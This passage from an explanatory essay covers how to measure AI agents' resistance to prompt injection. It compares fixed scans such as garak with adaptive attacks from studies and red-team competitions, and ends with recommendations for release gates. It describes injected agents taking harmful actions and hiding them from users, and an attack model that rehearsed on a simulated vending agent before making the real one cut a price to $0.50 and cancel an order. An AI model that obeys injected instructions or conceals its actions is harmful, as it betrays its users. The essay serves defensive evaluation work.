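| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |

A scan using the fixed attack would have given all eight versions of GPT-5 Mini a perfect score, although the search broke them in 47% to 81% of scenarios. PIGuard gave Gemini some protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

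Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences, such as Spotlighting, made the models no more robust. That seems too harsh for GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, the search succeeded in 47% of the 80 scenarios instead of 75%, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

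They also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would certainly fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the 12 results don't show that every possible defence fails.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage probably came from having so many different people.

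### What a large gap leaves unproven

Adaptive attacks are stronger by design, and they also beat systems that nobody tuned to a test. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, the attack success rate rose from 30% to 100%. A jump from 2% to 96% therefore does not prove that the developers tuned their defence to the test.

Meta SecAlign allows a better comparison because Nasr and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, the model its developers trained further to make it. The training cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 35% to 5%, but that of the search only from 100% to 96%. The search did need more queries after the training, with the median rising from 14 to 37 in scenarios where it succeeded.

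Most of the improvement didn't carry over to stronger attacks, but this doesn't show that the developers deliberately tuned the model to AgentDojo's attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, the developers trained the model on template attacks in a setting without tools, so they may never have used AgentDojo's. Their examples may have been too narrow, since fixed examples don't change as the model learns to resist them. Evidence of deliberate tuning would have to come from training records or the developers' own account. Similarly, CAISI's result shows that the old attacks were a poor guide to the model's security, but not that Anthropic trained on them.

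Adaptive attacks can still show whether a repair helped. The developer runs the same attacker with the same budget against the system before and after the repair. If the attacker succeeds less often, the repair made the system harder for that attacker to break, whatever the developer's motives were.

### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a larger competition with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user.

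Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average over good and bad attacks. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants would probably have found more working attacks in a longer competition.

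Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models could therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked on, so a single success may be partly luck.

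The organisers divided the data according to who might misuse it or train on it:

- The public got the scenarios, the scoring software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had worked on no closed model.
- Each AI company got the attacks on its own models and on open models.
- CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute got everything.

Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark on request. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that companies can train defences on their share, while the held-out part keeps the benchmark useful.

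CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions especially for models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan has run new rounds of the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds between the first quarter and August of 2026.

New rounds are necessary because an adaptive attack becomes a fixed probe once someone records it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

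### Results on newer models

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether those low rates meant the problem was solved. They attacked with 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. The agents could query the target up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
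|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

The stronger attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of scenarios, although the model looks invulnerable when tested only against the weaker one. The success rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 queries, so a larger query budget might raise it further.

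These rates probably exceed what an attacker would achieve in a real product, because Google DeepMind switched off the defences outside the model. The attacker's goal was also a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor. A model that carries out such an action might still refuse to delete someone's files.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. After the team corrected a grading error, none of the recorded human attacks from the 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red made new attacks in the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. On other tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task that OpenAI had left out of the training,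 GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

The model again looked most secure against the old human attacks. Even the 4% figure comes from an attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained against, so a different attacker might succeed more often. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, in which attackers had a 20.0% chance of beating GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts and a 2.0% chance of beating Anthropic's own Opus 5. The two companies' figures for GPT-5.6 need not conflict, because a success rate of a few percent per attempt could easily reach 20% over 15 attempts.

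### Cost, skill and comparability

Adaptive tests can take a lot of computing power, time or money. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker may need up to 32,000 queries to test one model, and GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as a late stage of training for OpenAI's recent products. Gray Swan's competition took three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Few developers could run such tests after every change to a system prompt.

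The results also depend heavily on which model writes the attacks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that stronger language models write more effective attacks, but models with safety training may refuse to write them. A target can therefore look secure because the attacking model refused the task.

Results from human attackers can also be misleading. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the measured attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without the PromptGuard guardrail and 23.8% with it. The guardrail is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants earned more for shorter attacks, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting variations on it, which may have raised the rate.

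Comparing results from different studies is even harder. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of 100 scenarios in one test, but a version of it beat the same model in only 6 of 80 in another. The second test used AgentDojo's scenarios, a different model as the attacker and only 25 queries, and it left Google's outside defences on. Researchers also rarely publish their attackers, because criminals could use them, so others usually can't run the same attacker on a newer model.

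Even a strong adaptive attack stops being a good measure of a defence if developers make beating it their target. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their own attacks this way. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until one search program fails may have learned only how to block the attacks that program tends to try. Those attacks can be narrow in range, since Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a few tricks. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best possible result for a defence is that a determined evaluation will "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

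### Reporting success within a budget

A clear way to report an adaptive test is to give the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once within a stated number of attempts. For example, a group of 16 agents running on Gemini 4 Argon attacked the same model, which had no outside defences, without seeing its reasoning. They succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. With 100 scenarios, the margins of error are about 7 and 9 points.

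Testers should measure attack success rates at several numbers of attempts, because the rate for one attempt doesn't predict the rates for more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100.

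Attack success depends on the setting and safeguards as much as on the number of attempts, so no single figure can describe Opus 4.6's resistance. VentureBeat reported that the model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

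The report should also say what counts as an attempt. CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times, whereas Kurakin and colleagues' agents revised their attacks after each result. Hofer and colleagues report a success rate against GPT-5 of about 5% per attempt and 30% within four attempts. These figures must come from different calculations, because if attempts succeed 5% of the time on average, the chance of at least one success in four can't exceed 20%.

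Attackers may also practise on a copy before they attack the real system. GPT-Red tried many messages in a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the real agent, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. Counting only the messages sent to the real machine would have made the attack look much easier than it was. Testers should therefore report practice queries and live attempts separately.

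Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate within 50 queries from 60% to 20% but leaves the rate within 500 queries at 90%. The repair slows attackers down without stopping them. That is useful if the company can block an attacker after a few dozen attempts, but much less so if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

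## Whether a scan score should serve as a pass mark

Few teams can run an adaptive test before every release, so many run an ordinary scan and set a minimum score. The sample release gate on Microsoft's engineering blog requires an agent to withstand more than 70% of attacks. garak's developers object to treating scan results as a benchmark, but buyers, regulators and release teams want a check they can repeat. The objections to approving a release because it passed a scan are strong, but the objections to blocking one because it failed are much weaker.

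### The objections of garak's authors

Derczynski and colleagues built garak for exploration and discovery, and they call it "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

One objection to using a scan score as a pass mark is that users can configure garak, so its output will and should differ between runs. A buyer can easily address this by specifying the version and settings, and garak's checksum helps show whether two runs are comparable.

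They also argue that a failure in one application may not matter in another, and that a model with no policy on what it should refuse can't violate one. One of garak's probes, for example, is mainly useful to someone who has put a spam or virus scanner in front of the model. This is a good argument against one pass mark for every product, but a company can still choose the probes and thresholds that suit its own product, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

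Another objection is that testers can only write a benchmark if they already know which failures to look for and which attacks cause them. People keep inventing attacks, so no list of them is ever complete. A pass therefore can't establish that a system is secure, but a failure that the scan finds still counts.

The most important objection to a pass mark is that developers tune their systems to known weaknesses. Derczynski and colleagues compare ageing prompt sets to MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits that researchers overfitted. As developers deal with the prompts in a set, the share that still represents real attacks shrinks. Imagine a set of 1,000 prompts, of which developers everywhere have trained on 900. A chatbot scores 96% if it withstands all 900 and 60 of the other 100. A year later, only 50 prompts are still unfamiliar, and the chatbot withstands 30 of them and all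 the familiar ones. Its score has risen to 98%, but it still withstands only 60% of unfamiliar attacks. Derczynski and colleagues consider this ageing natural and acceptable if people are aware of it. A pass mark speeds up the ageing because it gives every developer a reason to work on the same prompts.

A threshold such as 70% is also arbitrary, since the probes have no common scale. This is why, according to garak's FAQ, the results are not scientifically valid.

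### What a repeatable check can do

Derczynski and colleagues do accept scans as part of a development pipeline. NVIDIA packages garak for use with its evaluation software, which it offers to teams as standardised building blocks. Its safety recipe for companies, now deprecated, compared garak results with "enterprise thresholds" before further training. The demand for a pass mark is understandable, because a buyer choosing among ten chatbots is unlikely to read ten hit logs, and a regulator needs a test that somebody else can repeat.

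A repeatable result may not apply to other attacks. NIST's publication AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its generalised accuracy, which has a wider margin of error. The fixed-benchmark figure is enough for a developer checking whether an update made the system worse on last month's attacks, but a buyer who wants to know how a product will handle next month's attacks needs the generalised one.

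Fixed probes suit the developer's question well. CrowdStrike is very critical of public benchmarks but still considers them useful as regression tests, which check whether an update has brought back an old fault. Old faults do come back. For example, one-shot persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

A minimum total score is a poor way to catch regressions. If a chatbot averages 99% across 50 equally weighted attack families and an update cuts its pass rate on one family from 100% to 40%, the total falls only to 97.8%, which still clears a 95% threshold. A regression test should therefore compare each family with the previous version and stop the release if any family gets clearly worse. This test can still miss a fault if the model has memorised the old prompts.

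### garak's tier-based score

garak provides an overall grade from 1 to 5, called the tier-based score, for people who insist on one number. Its developers warn that relying on this score instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions".

The score depends on how garak ranks its probes. According to garak's notes on the ranking, tier 1 is for the probes of most concern, generally including the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks. Tier 2 typically includes requests for malware. Tier 3 is for probes whose importance depends on the application, generally including encoding attacks. The single score leaves out tier 3, so a system could fail every encoding probe in that tier without lowering its score.

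The calculation has four steps:

1. For each pairing of probe and detector, garak keeps the lower of two grades, one for the pass rate and one relative to other models.
2. It takes the harmonic mean of the grades within tier 1, and does the same for tier 2. For n grades, the harmonic mean is n / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ), which gives low grades extra weight.
3. It averages the two results, counting tier 1 twice.
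4. It rounds to one decimal place.

Take a system with tier 1 grades of 5, 5 and 1, and tier 2 grades of 4 and 4:

Tier 1: 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.14

Tier 2: 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4

Score: (2 × 2.14 + 4) / 3 = 2.76, or 2.8 after rounding.

With ordinary averages in step 2, the same system would score 3.8, so the harmonic mean makes the failure more visible. It also gives the developer a strong reason to work on the worst probe. Raising the 1 to a 2 lifts the score to 3.6, while raising both tier 2 grades to 5 lifts it only to 3.1. The incentive is sensible if the developer fixes the problem, but a filter for that probe's prompts would raise the score just as much.

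In a longer scan, one failure can have little effect on the score. A system with nineteen tier 1 grades of 5, one tier 1 grade of 1, and the same tier 2 grades scores 4.1, compared with 4.7 without the failure. It would pass if the pass mark were 4. In its ordinary reports, garak combines grades by taking the lowest, which would give this system a 1.

A middling grade can hide serious weaknesses. garak reserves its two lowest grades for pass rates below 40% and for results clearly below the average of other models. A system that withstands only 45% of the attacks in every probe could therefore score 3 or more if other models do no better. The notes on tiers suggest a much stricter reading for deployed systems, in which any pass rate under 100% on a tier 1 probe may point to an exploitable weakness.

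### Grading against other models

The relative grade comes from a group of models that garak's developers have already scanned. According to garak's *Calibration* page, they look for recent models of various sizes, prefer ones with open weights and take no more than two from any provider. For each pairing of probe and detector, garak calculates

z = (p − m) / s,

where p is the system's pass rate, m is the group's average and s is its standard deviation, a measure of how far the group's scores spread. A positive z is better than average. This helps readers interpret a hard probe, since a pass rate of 50% is impressive if most models manage 20%.

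But z can't reveal overfitting that the whole group shares. If every model has trained on the same public jailbreaks and gained b points, then

z = ((p + b) − (m + b)) / s = (p − m) / s,

and the inflation cancels out. Choosing models from different providers doesn't help if they all used the same public data.

A developer can even get a worse relative grade by keeping the public probes out of training. Suppose the models in the group were trained on those probes and withstand an average of 95% of them, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but only about 60% of new attacks. A similar model that scores 96% on the probes gets a z of +0.3. Another developer doesn't train on the probes, and its model withstands 86% of them and 85% of new attacks. This model is by far the most secure, but its z is −3, which garak would label much worse than average. If buyers demand an average result, this developer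 will have to start training on the probes. Running the whole group on fresh probes would expose the problem, because the group's average would fall.

NVIDIA's garak-based security figure has the same weakness, because it counts the probes on which a model beats the average. It also counts a narrow shortfall on a probe the same as a complete failure.

### Two antivirus vendors in 2015

The antivirus industry had a similar problem with independent tests that vendors used to advertise their products. In spring 2015, three leading testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, penalised two Chinese vendors within about a week.

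The first was Qihoo 360, whose product contained several detection engines. In their joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, the labs reported that every copy Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine switched on and Qihoo's own switched off. As far as they could determine, customers in Qihoo's main markets got the reverse. The labs' data suggested that those customers had considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms. Qihoo confirmed the difference only after several requests for details. The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given its products that year.

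South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reports that Qihoo denied supplying a different version to the labs and said it would stop taking part in their tests. Customers could change the engine settings themselves. The labs had already answered that defence in their statement, pointing out that most people never change the defaults.

The other vendor, Tencent, had gamed a test of how much its product slowed a computer. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that a sudden improvement had made the lab suspicious. Tencent's product recognised the lab's test programs by name and skipped scanning them. Its list of programs to skip covered exactly those in the test, including some obscure ones, and grew each month to match the next test. When the lab renamed the programs,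 the product became much slower.

The shortcut was also a security risk, because malware could have escaped scanning by using a name on the list. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015), John Hawes of Virus Bulletin suggested that Tencent kept up with the tests through the data its software sent back from each user, which made it very hard to keep anything secret from the company. Tencent also lost its awards for the year, and Virus Bulletin promised stricter controls.

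### How far the antivirus comparison holds

A chatbot vendor could do much as Qihoo did, by scanning its product with a strict guardrail and selling it with a looser one. The labs usually guarded against this by testing the current public version with its default settings, a policy that AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2015) sets out. A buyer can do the same by scanning a chatbot through an ordinary customer account. But Qihoo had also posted its test configuration on pages of its website that looked public, so a tester has to confirm that real customers get the same product. This is harder with a hosted chatbot, since the provider can change it the day after the scan.

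The labs also became more specific about what they had tested. AV-TEST began listing Qihoo's engines next to the product name, and in October 2017 it gave one product 1 point for protection with the default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. These scores are for a later product and don't measure the difference in 2015, but they show how much a certificate can depend on one setting.

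Testing the public version wouldn't have caught Tencent, which shipped its shortcut to everyone. Its shortcut is more like a filter that recognises a scanner's exact prompts, and renaming the test programs is like rewording the probes. The antivirus result is easier to interpret, because a renamed program does the same thing as before, so a drop in speed shows that the software was treating the test programs differently because of their names. A reworded attack may succeed simply because it is harder to resist. Blocking a known jailbreak can also protect customers a little, while Tencent's shortcut could only weaken protection.

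The biggest difference is who runs the test. The antivirus labs were outsiders who could revoke certificates. A developer who runs garak on his own product faces no such penalty unless a buyer or regulator creates one. Penalties also deter only deliberate gaming, which is what both vendors had done. They can't deter a team that unknowingly bought contaminated training data in the same way.

### Separating test writers from builders

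CrowdStrike draws a similar lesson from the security industry's past, when products that passed canned tests often failed to stop attackers who adapted. It says it now separates the people who develop its evaluations from those who design its products, and regularly changes its validation sets. The reasoning is the same as for hidden probes, but CrowdStrike gives no figures on how well these measures work.

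The separation has to cover rewards as well as access to files, because a tester whose bonus depends on the release date has much the same incentive as the builder. Even when the tester is independent, every score reveals something about the scanner, so the number of scans still matters.

### What a vendor should disclose

A buyer who receives only a percentage can't tell what it means. At a minimum, the vendor should also disclose the following:

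| Disclosure | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Scanner version, settings and checksum | Compare only scans that match |
| Model version, system prompt and guardrails | Check that the scanned product is the one on sale |
| Number of scans, and how the vendor chose the one it reports | Allow for lucky results and repeated tuning |
| Any use of the probes in training or filters, with "unknown" as a permitted answer | Decide how much a pass says about other attacks |

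The third row matters because the highest-scoring of fifty equally good versions can score almost 5 points too high on a 200-probe scan. CrowdStrike similarly says that published benchmark results probably come from unusually strong runs and are unlikely to be repeated.

Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* describes a registry of guardrail scores that already enforces some of this. The registry records each score's dataset version, metric, threshold, label meanings and test software. It ranks two scores together only if all of these match, and it leaves a missing score blank instead of treating it as zero. A separate field flags contamination. In the sample record, a prompt-injection detector from the company deepset has a score of 0.91, which is flagged because deepset trained on the same dataset. Flagging the score seems better than deleting it, since it may still be useful for regression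 tests.

Buyers can also ask for garak's full report file. It would let them check for mistakes by the detectors, but it wouldn't show how many other scans the vendor ran and threw away, so they must either trust the vendor or have someone else run the scan. A contract could make false disclosures grounds for a refund, which would give buyers some of the power the antivirus labs had.

### Letting a failure block without letting a pass approve

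Tuning systems to a scan weakens a pass as evidence much more than it weakens a failure. Suppose 20% of the systems that reach a release gate are too vulnerable to ship, and that before anyone tunes to the scan, it fails 90% of the vulnerable systems and 5% of the sound ones. Once developers know the probes, it fails only 10% of the vulnerable systems and 1% of the sound ones.

| | Chance that a system which failed is vulnerable | Chance that a system which passed is vulnerable |
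|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 82% | 3% |
| After tuning | 71% | 19% |

After tuning, a pass barely changes the release team's estimate of the chance that the system is vulnerable, which was 20% before the scan. A failure is still strong evidence of vulnerability, because a system that fails against a well-known jailbreak its developer had every opportunity to prepare for probably has other weaknesses.

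A sensible gate would therefore stop any system that fails an important probe, but require other evidence before approving one that passes. That evidence could come from sealed probes or from an adaptive attack with a stated budget. A small company that can't afford either for every update could save them for major changes and use the fixed scan in between to check for regressions. Developers would also have less reason to try to gain the last few points, because a higher score wouldn't get the product released.

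Some blocks will be mistakes, because detectors raise false alarms and some flagged behaviour is acceptable in a particular product. Someone outside the development team should read the flagged replies and be able to overrule the scan, with a written reason. If the failure is real, the repaired system should have to withstand new prompts from the same attack family as well as the original probe, since a filter for the probe's exact text would be enough to pass it again. The gate should also block a system that refuses too many harmless requests, or developers could get past it by making the product useless.
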